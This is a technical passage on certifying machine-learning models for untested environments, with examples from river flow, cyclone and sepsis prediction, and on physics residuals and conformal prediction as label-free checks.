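The most common fault is leakage between the training and test data. Two gauges a few kilometres apart on one river record nearly the same water, so if one is in the training data and the other in the test, a model can score well because it has learned that river. The same problem arises with two detectors on one freeway, since a traffic jam passes both. The certifier should hold out the whole river or freeway, and preferably test on a different period as well, because one storm can flood several rivers at once. Plotting scores against distance from the nearest training site shows whether they fall with distance. If they do, the relevant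 scores come from test sites about as far from the training sites as the target is.

A developer can also use the test environment to choose the model. *Domain Generalization* lists three ways to choose among candidate models, which are to compare their scores on held-back data from the training environments, on a further environment reserved for the purpose, or on a sample from the test environment itself. Only the first two are possible when the target has no labels. Several specialised training methods had appeared to do well on a set of digits with misleading colours, similar to the one Weber and colleagues used. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found most of those gains vanish when the test environment plays no part in choosing the model.

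Both legitimate ways of choosing between candidate models have drawbacks. The candidate that scores best on held-back source data may not be the best in a new environment, for the same reason that a Californian test score does not certify a model for Tennessee. Reserving an environment for the choice leaves one fewer for testing. A certifier with only five environments may reasonably prefer to keep all five for testing and have the developer choose on source data.

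Reporting only the best run is similarly misleading. A model that fails in 30% of environments has a 2.8% chance of passing in all ten test environments. If a developer trains 20 such models whose failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes in all ten is 44%. In practice, versions of a model tend to fail in the same environments, which lowers the figure, but the certifier still needs to know how many runs there were and how each one did.

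### Equal scores, different models

Even a properly run test of one model may not apply to the next model trained the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same error on held-back source data. These models may behave very differently in a new environment, and the developer gets one of them more or less arbitrarily.

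One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But infections peak at 30% of the population with the first pair and at 1.5% with the second. Fitting the early data more carefully can't settle which pair is right, so epidemiologists use outside information, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

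Neural networks have many parameters, and training starts them at random values that depend on a number called the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a common image classifier that differed only in the seed. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary images did not clearly tend to do best on damaged ones. Pairs of copies disagreed on about 16% of ordinary images and about 51% of images in another collection, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

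Most of the loss on pixelated images was common to all 50 copies, so underspecification explains the spread between copies but not the fall from 76% to 20%. The spread matters more when the average is acceptable. The same team also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Sampling error would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007), though the new camera supplied only 287 images. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

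The paper contrasts this with structural failure, in which learning the wrong behaviour improves a model's score on the source data. A model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so any accurate model would have used them, but new patients would not have them. Retraining the model several times helps a certifier tell the two problems apart. If every copy fails in the same way in a held-out environment, the training data or the inputs need to change. If only some copies fail, the training procedure can produce a good model, but the certifier can't identify it from source scores.

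### Checks on why a model succeeded

The simplest check, if the developer can afford it, is to train several copies with different seeds. If all ten copies pass in a held-out environment, the training recipe probably determines the behaviour that mattered there. If only six pass, the certifier knows that any one copy's success was partly luck. The developer may then pick one of the six, but must test it in another held-out environment because the first was used to choose it.

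D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, which probe behaviour that an ordinary test score doesn't cover. One kind, the stratified test, scores the model separately on different groups of cases. For traffic, these could be roads with few trucks and roads with many. The results are hard to interpret when the groups are small. Among ten copies of a skin-disease classifier, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one of the four types the team examined.

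A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from a new camera or detector readings with added noise. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output responds as it should. In one such test, language models rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". A model without gender stereotypes would on average give both pairs the same rating. Researchers trained 100 copies, which all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary version of the task. They then measured how closely each copy's gender associations followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so copies with similar scores relied on the stereotype to very different degrees.

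If the certifier suspects a shortcut, the developer can remove it, for example by painting over the ink marks, and score the model again. A large drop in the score shows that the model depended on the marks. Retraining without them then shows how well a model can perform using the rest of the image. This test works only if somebody thinks of the shortcut first, and the hip-fracture model discussed earlier used hospital routines that are hard to see in an X-ray.

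A certifier who understands why a model transfers should also be able to predict where it will fail. The certifier should record these predictions before seeing any scores, because it is easy to find a plausible reason for any result afterwards. Suppose the certifier correctly predicts which five of ten held-out environments the model will fail in. Someone who knew only that there would be five failures would have a 1 in 252 chance of guessing all five. If the certifier instead correctly predicted success in all ten, the result would not favor their explanation over any other that predicted the same. Including some environments where failure seems likely therefore makes the test more informative, although developers have little incentive to do so.

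### Rivers without gauges

Hydrologists have more held-out environments than almost anyone else. An ungauged basin is an area drained by a river whose flow nobody records, and conventional river models need a long local record for calibration. The International Association of Hydrological Sciences made prediction in ungauged basins its main problem from 2003 to 2012, but reported at the end of that decade that most of the progress had been in basins with gauges.

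In 2019, Frederik Kratzert and colleagues instead trained a single neural network on many gauged basins together, an approach that *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) describes and reuses. The network was an LSTM, which carries a memory forward through a sequence, in this case daily weather. It also receives fixed characteristics of each basin, so it can learn how different kinds of rivers respond to the same rain. For an ungauged basin, the user supplies the local weather and characteristics.

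Nearing and colleagues, including Kratzert, extended this to the whole world with records from 5,680 gauges. They divided the gauges into random groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the others. They also left the test years out of training, so both the place and the period were new to the model. They compared its predictions with those of GloFAS, the European Commission's global flood forecasting system. GloFAS had an advantage in this comparison, because its developers had calibrated it on some of the gauges and years in the test.

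The new model still did better at 70% of gauges for floods expected once in two years, and at 60% for floods expected once in five. For ten-year floods, it was better at 49% and at least as good at 76%. For floods up to the five-year size, its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates.

These results compare two systems, but a certifier also needs to know how well the better one performs. The team used the F1 score, which combines the share of flood warnings that were correct with the share of floods that had a warning. For five-year floods, the new model's average F1 was 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific, its best region, and 0.21 in South America, its worst. An agency that required reliable warnings of such floods might reject the model in both regions, even though it beat the other system.

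Splitting gauges at random also allows leakage, since a test gauge may have neighbours in the training data. Nearing and colleagues ran further tests that left out whole river systems, climate zones and continents. In an earlier American study, *Prediction in ungauged regions with sparse flow duration curves* (2020), Feng, Lawson and Shen held out entire regions. Their LSTM reached a median Kling-Gupta efficiency of 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Adding a rough local record of how often the river exceeds various flows raised the median to 0.62. Feng and colleagues also warn that the basic models might sometimes produce catastrophic results because they represent their inputs inaccurately. Combining models that used different inputs made transfer to new regions more dependable.

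The most likely reason the model succeeded is that water runs off land by the same processes everywhere, and that the thousands of training basins include some that resemble almost any new one. The failures only partly fit this explanation. The model tended to do worse in large basins and in dry ones, and dry basins are hard for every kind of river model because their flow rises and falls sharply.

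Nearing and colleagues also tested whether the failures were predictable. A second model used only mapped characteristics to predict whether the flood model's score at an unseen gauge would be above or below average, and was right 73% of the time. That is useful for deciding where to investigate further, but too unreliable for defining an operating envelope. Predicting whether the flood model or GloFAS would be better at a given gauge was harder still. Where GloFAS was better, the second model wrongly chose the flood model 70% of the time.

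Some later tests provide less evidence than their titles suggest, because they don't use measurements as labels. Akinrele, Halgren and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Transformer and LSTM Frameworks for Prediction in Ungauged Basins*, found that an LSTM predicted upstream flows better than a Transformer, but those flows were simulated by the US National Water Model. *Historical hydrometric context and explainable multi-horizon evaluation of a GloFAS-derived discharge product*, a study of a river in Ecuador, describes its own work of this type as emulating another model's output, and explains that only comparison with withheld gauge records can establish skill on a real river.

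### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Weather researchers have created held-out environments by deleting the strongest storms from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the team removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals in the tropics. This removed roughly the cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five classes. They then tested the model on 20 storms of about Category 5 from 2018 to 2023.

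Removing the samples with strong storms shortened the training set by 25%, so the team also made a control set by removing the same amount of data at random while keeping all the strong storms. Two more sets left out strong storms from only one ocean, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The team trained five models with different seeds on each of these four sets and on the full data, for a total of 25 models.

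Models trained with the full data or the control data forecast the strengthening of the 20 storms fairly well but underestimated it somewhat. Models trained without any strong tropical cyclones failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the first two groups reached Category 5 strength. Every forecast from the third group had the storm weakening at first, and none came close to its real intensity. The third group still predicted the storms' paths about as well as the others and had similar scores for ordinary global weather, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. All five seeds behaved this way, so the failure was structural rather than due to chance.

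The models trained without strong tropical cyclones from one ocean did much better in that ocean than the models trained without any strong tropical cyclones. They forecast intensification for every storm tested, although in the Western Pacific they matched the full model on only 3 of 13. Training on strong cyclones from another ocean evidently helped, while training on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the different physics of those storms. The main comparison used 5,100 forecasts for each version of the model, but these cover only 20 storms, and the evidence about transfer between oceans comes from only two oceans.

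A real storm later provided a similar test. In April 2024, it dropped 60 mm of rain over Dubai in 12 hours, averaged over an area of 100 by 100 km. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the most in their training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, many of which brought as much rain or more, rather than extrapolating from weaker rain to stronger.

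The two explanations imply opposite results if those other storms are made weaker. The team capped the storms' rainfall at 30 mm in the training data, left the Dubai data unchanged and trained GraphCast further on the altered set. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm. It still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and its global scores over 72 other dates barely changed. The experiment applies the shortcut check to a successful forecast, and it gives good grounds for crediting that success to the distant storms. It covered only GraphCast and one event, and it altered a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch.

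AI forecasts of hurricanes have since become among the best available. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones. In 2023 and 2024, its average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European weather centre's physics-based system. The AI model's three-day forecasts of wind speed were also 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model. The team used storms from 2022 to settle the design and then froze it before scoring later years, which avoided the common fault of tuning a design on the test years. For each test year, they retrained the model on data up to the end of the year before.

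This progress doesn't contradict the deletion experiment, because WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on strong storms. It learned from global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database probably also explains much of the improvement in wind speed forecasts. Global weather data have a grid spacing of about 28 km, which is too coarse to record a cyclone's peak winds, so models trained only on such data forecast peak winds that are too weak. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found this pattern in general-purpose AI models. The best of them forecast location more accurately than the European system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated peak winds.

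Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that the European centre's physics-based model still consistently beats GraphCast and other leading AI models on record-breaking weather extremes. For a certifier, the relevant limit is therefore the strongest event of the same physical kind anywhere in the training data. A local record may lie well within that limit, as in Dubai, but this doesn't guarantee a good forecast. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm for five other storms that each brought more than 90 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm.

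### A sepsis model at outside hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the medical-records company Epic released a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. Each new hospital therefore tested whether the model could transfer without adaptation.

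Outside researchers began publishing such tests in 2021. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 on a scale equivalent to the c-statistic, where 0.5 is chance. A hospital that had read only one of these studies could have concluded that the model was good or that it was useless, depending on the study.

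Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the poor results. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect infection, so the model could score well by repeating their judgement, the same sort of shortcut as the ink marks. Another is that its developers had tested it against nonclinical outcome labels, which poorly match the clinical definition that hospitals care about.

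Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues evaluated it at four health systems, on 227,091 hospital visits, while the first version ran silently in the background. The second version scored higher at every site, with a range of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. The team also checked for the shortcut by scoring the models only up to the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood test. The second version's scores fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, while the first version's fell more sharply.

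All four health systems tuned the second version on their own past patients before using it, so the improvement is not evidence that the model transfers without local data. Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge how it performs without tuning. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

The sites still differed after tuning. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospital in Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and the Emory hospitals in Georgia at 37, so using Emory's alarm level in Michigan would have missed many more patients. At each site's own alarm level, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis on arrival and worse at the two specialist centres, whose patients were sicker and tended to stay longer. A new hospital can compare its patients with those at these sites, but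 four sites are too few to show which of these differences affected the model's performance.

Each site's score is precise to about 0.01 because the site had tens of thousands of visits. But if the four sites were a random sample of health systems whose scores follow a bell curve, their scores of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 would give a 95% prediction range for a fifth system of 0.71 to 1, the maximum. More patients from the same four systems would hardly narrow this range. With the same average and spread from 20 systems, it would start at about 0.77.

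## Checking predictions against known laws

Traffic, rivers and airflow have governing equations, which are available even for a place that nobody has measured. A certifier can therefore calculate a model's physics residual there, meaning how far its predictions are from satisfying those equations, without any labels and usually with little computation. A hospital cannot check sepsis predictions this way, because no equation specifies what a correct one must look like.

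### Vehicles in, vehicles out

On a road without junctions, the number of vehicles between two points changes only when vehicles enter at one end or leave at the other. Let ρ be the density, in vehicles per metre, and q the flow, in vehicles per second past a fixed point. If more vehicles flow into a short stretch than out of it, the density there rises, so

*∂ρ/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0.*

The first term is how fast density changes over time at one place, and the second is how fast flow changes along the road.

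This equation contains flow as well as density, so a density prediction alone is not enough to check it. Traffic engineers therefore add a relation between density and speed. In the simplest one, which Greenshields and colleagues published in 1935, speed falls in a straight line as density ρ rises, from the free-flow speed v on an empty road to zero at the jam density ρₘ. Flow is density times speed, or vρ(1 − ρ/ρₘ). With a free-flow speed of 25 metres per second and a jam density of 150 vehicles per kilometre, traffic at 30 vehicles per kilometre moves at 20 metres per second, and 0.6 vehicles pass each second.

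Putting this flow into the conservation equation gives

*∂ρ/∂t + v(1 − 2ρ/ρₘ) ∂ρ/∂x = 0.*

For a predicted density, the left side is the physics residual at that place and time. The physics loss is the square of this residual, averaged over the road.

The Greenshields relation is only a rough summary of how people drive, so a large residual can mean that the prediction is wrong or that local drivers don't follow the formula.

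### A network trained at one speed

Mupupuni and colleagues developed their certification method in two papers. The first, *Science based AI model certification for untrained operational environments* (Mupupuni, Guntu and colleagues, 2024), describes a simulation of 50 seconds of traffic on a road 1,000 metres long. At the start, the traffic density is 130 vehicles per kilometre on the first 200 metres, close to the jam density of 150. It is 60 on the next 300 metres and 30 on the last 500. They used a standard numerical method to calculate the density every 2 metres and every 0.1 seconds for a free-flow speed of 25 metres per second, which gives about 250,000 values.

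The team trained a neural network with ten hidden layers of 40 units on 15,000 (6%) of these values. Its density error was 17.81% in the environment that supplied the training data. This error is the square root of the summed squared errors divided by the square root of the summed squared true densities. It was larger at higher and lower free-flow speeds.

In the later paper, Mupupuni and colleagues used the comparison to decide whether an agency should reuse a model. They generated traffic at nine free-flow speeds, kept everything else the same and calculated a "normalised physics loss" for the network at each speed. The agency may reuse the model if the loss is at most 2, should refine it with more data or a physics-based correction if the loss is between 2 and 5, and should discard it if the loss is above 5.

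| Free-flow speed (m/s) | Reported loss | Verdict | Fitted parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4 | discard | 6.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 | refine | 3.7 |
| 15 | 1.9 | reuse | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1.0 | reuse | 1.0 |
| 25 (training) | 0.8 | reuse | 0.9 |
| 30 | 1.8 | reuse | 1.7 |
| 35 | 3.3 | refine | 3.4 |
| 40 | 6.0 | discard | 6.0 |
| 45 | 9.4 | discard | 9.4 |

The last column is not from the paper. It comes from working out what a residual check would measure in this experiment.

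### What the loss measures

The paper gives no formula for the physics loss. According to the text, the team compared the network's predictions with "conservation law simulations", which suggests that the loss measures the difference between predicted and simulated densities. The loss could also be the residual defined above, and the nine numbers help decide between the two.

Suppose a density field satisfies the traffic equation exactly at free-flow speed v. Then ∂ρ/∂t equals −v(1 − 2ρ/ρₘ) ∂ρ/∂x everywhere. Put the same field into the equation for a different speed w, and the residual is

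*(w − v)(1 − 2ρ/ρₘ) ∂ρ/∂x.*

Everything after the first bracket depends only on the field, so doubling the change in speed doubles the residual and quadruples the squared loss. A network's predictions satisfy even the training equation only roughly, which adds a constant and a term proportional to w − v to the loss, but for a fixed field the loss is still exactly a parabola in w.

The reported losses fit the parabola 0.81 + 0.01754 × (w − 22.86)² to within 0.1 at all nine speeds, which is a demanding test because a parabola has only three adjustable numbers. If the losses came from comparing densities, the curve should flatten at large changes in speed, because densities can't go below zero or above the jam value, which limits the squared difference. The reported curve doesn't flatten, so the residual is a better reading of the losses than a comparison of densities. The fit can't exclude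 every alternative, since comparing the flows that the Greenshields formula gives at two speeds would also produce a parabola.

The fit also suggests that the network predicted the same densities in all nine environments, as it would if its only inputs were place and time. If so, only the free-flow speed varied in the test, and the certifier had to know that speed to write down the equation. The verdicts amount to a rule that the model can be reused at free-flow speeds between about 15 and 31 metres per second and should be discarded below 7 or above 38. A certifier could apply that rule without running the model again.

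A model that takes readings from local detectors would predict different densities for each road. Its residual could then reveal something the certifier didn't know, such as predictions in which vehicles vanish between detectors. The published experiment doesn't test this.

If the loss really was a comparison with simulated densities, the agency would also have to simulate the target road. That simulation needs the starting densities and the traffic entering at each end, but the agency lacks detailed data from the road. The certificate would then be only as reliable as the simulator.

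### Wrong predictions that pass, right ones that fail

Any density that is constant in space and time, including that of an empty road, has a residual of zero at every free-flow speed because both derivatives are zero. The simulated road is one kilometre long and starts with 59 vehicles. A model that always predicts 59 vehicles per kilometre gets the starting total right and has a lower loss than the trained network at every speed, but it misses the dense traffic at one end and the open road at the other.

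Counting vehicles at both ends would catch some of these errors. The earlier paper lists 0.4 vehicles entering and 0.3 leaving per second during the first 20 seconds, so the total should rise from 59 to 61. But these counts are data from the target, and they cannot show whether the model puts the vehicles in the right places.

An accurate prediction can also have a large residual. At the tail of a queue, density jumps within a few metres, and a neural network usually replaces the jump with a steep slope. Halving the slope's length brings the prediction closer to the truth but roughly doubles the slope's contribution to the squared loss.

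The experiment could not test the case where the equation is only approximately right, because the simulated drivers followed the Greenshields relation exactly. Real traffic deviates from it, especially on a freeway with many trucks, so even the true densities in Tennessee would have a residual. Both papers call for tests on real data.

The cut-offs of 2 and 5 have no stated connection to a tolerable error, so the verdict provides no value of *e* for a certificate. Because the simulation provides the true density at every speed, the team could have plotted density error against physics loss and set the cut-offs where the error became unacceptable. The network qualified for reuse at 25 metres per second with an error of 17.81%, on the same road and in the same 50 seconds that supplied its training data. On a road with about 60 vehicles per kilometre, that error is roughly 11 vehicles per kilometre,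 which is too large for many uses.

### Ranking predictions of airflow

Fluid dynamics provides a better test of residuals because researchers have compared them with true errors over hundreds of flows. Engineers calculate the air's speed and pressure around a wing by solving equations for the conservation of mass and momentum. AirfRANS is a public collection of about 1,000 such solutions for wing cross-sections, each of which took about 25 minutes to compute on 16 processor cores. A neural network trained on these solutions can predict a new flow in seconds.

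Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, calculated the residuals of such predictions for 200 test cases and measured their rank correlation with the true errors. This is 1 if a larger residual always goes with a larger error and 0 if there is no tendency either way. The correlation was 0.40 for their weakest network, 0.61 for a much more accurate one and 0.85 for a third design. The third figure is high partly because that network's errors vary widely in size, which makes them easier to rank.

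The residual was much less informative about where the errors lay within a flow. Its rank correlation with error across individual grid cells was only 0.22. A certifier can use the residual to decide which predictions to distrust, but not to identify which parts of a prediction are accurate.

An engineer can use the residual to decide which predictions to reject, and run the full calculation for those cases instead. If the engineer knew the true errors, rejecting the worst 10% of predictions would reduce the average error of the rest as much as possible. Rejecting the 10% with the largest residuals achieved about 67% of that reduction. Jabbary and Ghanavati also trained five copies of the network and measured how far their predictions differed. Combining this spread with the residual achieved about 91%. Computing the residual takes about a thousandth of a second per case, while using five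 networks requires about five times as much computation for each prediction.

The results under changed conditions matter most for certification, and they varied. When the team tested the weakest network on angles between wing and airflow that were absent from training, the correlation was 0.31. In a similar test on new Reynolds numbers, which express an object's size and speed relative to the fluid's viscosity, it was 0.75. Adding a second network that corrected the first one's output raised the correlation for new angles to 0.75. On a different dataset, with slower, smoother flows around blunt objects, the correlation averaged 0.77 even though the largest objects were absent from training.

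The team also used a network trained on wings to predict the airflow around a cylinder. The prediction was visibly wrong, and away from the surface its residual was about seven times that of good wing predictions, after adjusting for air speed. The test covered only one kind of shape, but it suggests that a residual can reveal a gross failure in a new environment.

However, a correlation only compares predictions with one another. If every prediction in the target is poor, rejecting the worst tenth still leaves the agency with poor predictions. The certifier needs other evidence to decide what residual is acceptable.

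Many developers train their models partly to reduce the physics loss, which probably makes the residual a less informative check on the model's error. When Jabbary and Ghanavati left the physics loss out of training for their weakest network, the correlation between residual and error rose from 0.40 to 0.61, and the predictions away from the wing's surface became more accurate. The certifier should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model to reduce the same residual.

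### Why the true flow has a residual

Jabbary and Ghanavati explain both the success of the residual in ranking and its limits with what they call the residual-floor theorem. Let r\* be the residual of the true flow, as calculated on the grid the check uses. If a prediction has a small error e, its residual is approximately

*r\* + Le,*

where L describes how the residual responds to small errors. When errors are large, Le usually dominates and the residual grows with the error. When they are small, most of the residual is r\*, which carries no information about the prediction.

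Across the 200 test cases, r\*, the residual of the true flow, had an average size of 0.19. It was nonzero because the grid was too coarse to represent the thin layer of slow air at the wing's surface, and because the equation omitted a turbulence term. Air moving at the same speed everywhere, as if there were no wing, has a residual of exactly zero. One network's predictions had a smaller residual than the true flow in 160 of the 200 cases.

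Reducing the residual can therefore make a prediction worse. In one experiment, a correction network repeatedly adjusted a predicted flow. Over the first three rounds, the mean squared error in horizontal velocity fell from 3.92 to 2.29, while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.54. But when the team applied only corrections that did not raise the residual, shrinking them if necessary to meet this condition, the true error fell in 89% of cases.

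Some errors do not affect the residual. For example, adding the same amount to the pressure everywhere leaves the residual unchanged, since the equations contain only differences in pressure. In the theorem, these are errors for which Le is zero. For traffic, the simplest case is a uniform road for which the model predicts the wrong uniform density.

A certifier can measure the floor wherever true answers exist. For the Californian freeways, the certifier puts the recorded densities into the traffic equation and calculates their residual. If the model's predictions have a residual about as large, the check cannot distinguish them from the recorded densities. The floor in Tennessee may be different, because its drivers may depart further from the Greenshields relation.

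### When a residual does bound the error

Bounding the error requires knowing how far a solution can move for a given change in the residual. For example, the approximate solution 1.4142 to the equation x² − 2 = 0 has a residual of about 0.000038 in size. Near this point, the left side changes about 2.83 times as fast as x, so the error is about 0.000038 divided by 2.83, or 0.0000136. For the equation x² = 0, the approximate solution 0.0062 has a residual of the same size, but its error is 0.0062, more than 400 times as large, because x² changes very little near zero.

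When an equation is ill-conditioned, an approximate solution can have a small residual and still be far from the true solution. *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory and in experiments that minimising the residual is an unreliable way to improve accuracy in such systems. Even driving the residual towards zero does not always make the approximations converge to the true solution. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) proves that they do converge under an added compactness condition, which, roughly, stops them from developing ever finer oscillations.

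The missing ingredient is a stability estimate, a proven limit on the error for a given residual. Katende (2026), in *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty*, states one for problems in which a hidden quantity must be inferred from measurements:

*error ≤ C × (data residual + physics residual + boundary residual + noise)ᵖ.*

The data residual is the prediction's mismatch with the measurements, and the boundary residual is its mismatch with known conditions at the edges or the start. C and p depend on the problem, p is at most 1, and the bound applies only to a specified class of solutions. Suppose the terms in brackets add up to 0.01 and C is 10. The error is then at most 0.1 if p is 1, but the bound rises to 1 if p is one half. The same residuals can therefore support a useful certificate for one problem but not for another.

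The constant traffic prediction has no physics residual, but it would have a large data or boundary residual if the certifier knew the density at a few places. Katende accepts a learned solution over a conventional one only if the learned solution's bound is no worse, within a set tolerance. An agency with an older traffic model could follow a similar rule if it had a stability estimate for its problem.

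A computer-assisted proof can sometimes supply the whole bound. Loh and Mireles James (2026), in *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, fitted simple models to data generated from two known equations and found a repeating solution in each model. They then combined the residual in the original equation, an approximate inverse, and limits on the nonlinear terms. The approximate inverse replaces the division by 2.83 in the example above. For the Mackey–Glass equation, a model of physiological control, this proved that a true repeating solution exists within 0.0006 of the model's solution. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in space and time, the distance was at most 0.00001.

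These error bounds are proved without labels, but each covers only one repeating solution. If a proof fails, the model may still be accurate, because the available estimates may be too loose. The method also assumes that the equation is exactly right. A road agency can't assume that about a formula for drivers' behaviour, so it has to get its error bound from labelled cases.

### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

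Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to put an interval around each prediction without assuming anything about how the model works. Suppose an agency has 19 labelled cases that the model was not trained on, and wants intervals that contain the true density 90% of the time. It proceeds as follows.

1. Run the finished model on the 19 cases and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors and take the 18th smallest, say 12 vehicles per kilometre.
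3. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus 12.

If the new case is like the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval contains the true density if that rank is 18 or lower. The probability of that is 18 in 20, which gives the 90% guarantee. In general, with n cases and an allowed failure rate of α, the agency takes the error whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

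"Like the other 19" means here that the 20 cases must be exchangeable, so that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Cases drawn at random from one environment are exchangeable, but 19 cases from California and one from Tennessee generally are not, because the Tennessee case may tend to have a larger error.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 cases the agency might have drawn. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) gives the distribution of true coverage across those sets. With 19 cases, the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, so an agency with an unlucky set could easily have intervals that succeed only 80% of the time. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

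If some predictions are much better than others, an interval of the same width everywhere is wider than the better ones need. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the physics residual R to adjust the width. It divides each recorded error by 1 + λ|R|, where λ is a chosen constant, takes the value at the required rank, and multiplies it by 1 + λ|R| for the new case. Predictions with larger residuals then get wider intervals. If the residual says little about the size of the error, the widths will match the errors poorly, but the guarantee for exchangeable cases still holds.

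The same paper withdraws an earlier theorem that claimed to bound the loss of coverage using only the change in inputs. In a counterexample, the input distributions match but coverage is zero. Conditional shift can easily cause this. For example, if the same detector readings correspond to 50 more vehicles per kilometre in Tennessee than in California, a model with small errors in California will miss the true value in Tennessee with every interval of plus or minus 12. The corrected theorem includes a condition on the relation between inputs and answers.

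Coverage sometimes holds despite a shift. Jabbary and Ghanavati set their intervals using familiar wing flows, then applied them to new angles and Reynolds numbers. The intervals still contained 90 to 94% of the true values, against a target of 90%, because the network's uncertainty estimates rose along with its errors. They describe this as an observation rather than a guarantee, and a certifier has no reason to expect the same of another model without testing it under similar shifts.

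### A guarantee without labels

In *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025) show how to use conformal prediction without labels, by ranking physics residuals instead of errors. The true solution should have a residual of zero, so a prediction's residual measures how far it departs from the law, even when the true solution is unknown.

The certifier runs the model on a set of inputs, calculates the residuals and takes the one with the required rank as the limit. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the residual for a new input will be no larger than this limit. The guarantee can apply to each point separately or to a whole predicted field. The method has been demonstrated on several physical equations and on models of plasma in fusion reactors.

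Because the calibration inputs need no labels, the certifier can draw them from Tennessee, the target environment. If the new inputs also come from Tennessee, the cases are exchangeable, which removes the main obstacle to using conformal prediction there. The resulting guarantee is valid for Tennessee, but it applies to residuals, not to the errors the agency needs to know about.

The model that always predicts 59 vehicles per kilometre has residuals of zero, so the limit is zero and every new prediction meets it. The guarantee holds however wrong the densities are. Less extreme models have the same problem. In tests on conditions unlike the training data, Gopakumar and colleagues found that coverage stayed close to 95% while prediction error grew by a factor of roughly 20 to 140. A worse model can keep the same coverage with a wider limit. The certifier would again need a stability estimate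 to turn the limit on residuals into a limit on error.

A certifier can learn more from the method by keeping the limit from the source environment and counting how many target predictions exceed it. Suppose 5% of Californian predictions exceed the limit, and 8 of 20 independent predictions for Tennessee roads do. If the residuals had the same distribution in both states, a count of 8 or more would occur about three times in a million. Either the model is less accurate in Tennessee or the equation describes traffic there less well, and the agency should find out which before using the model. Even if none of the 20 exceeded the limit, the predictions could still be wrong in ways that don't violate the equation.

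## Comparing the new environment with the training data

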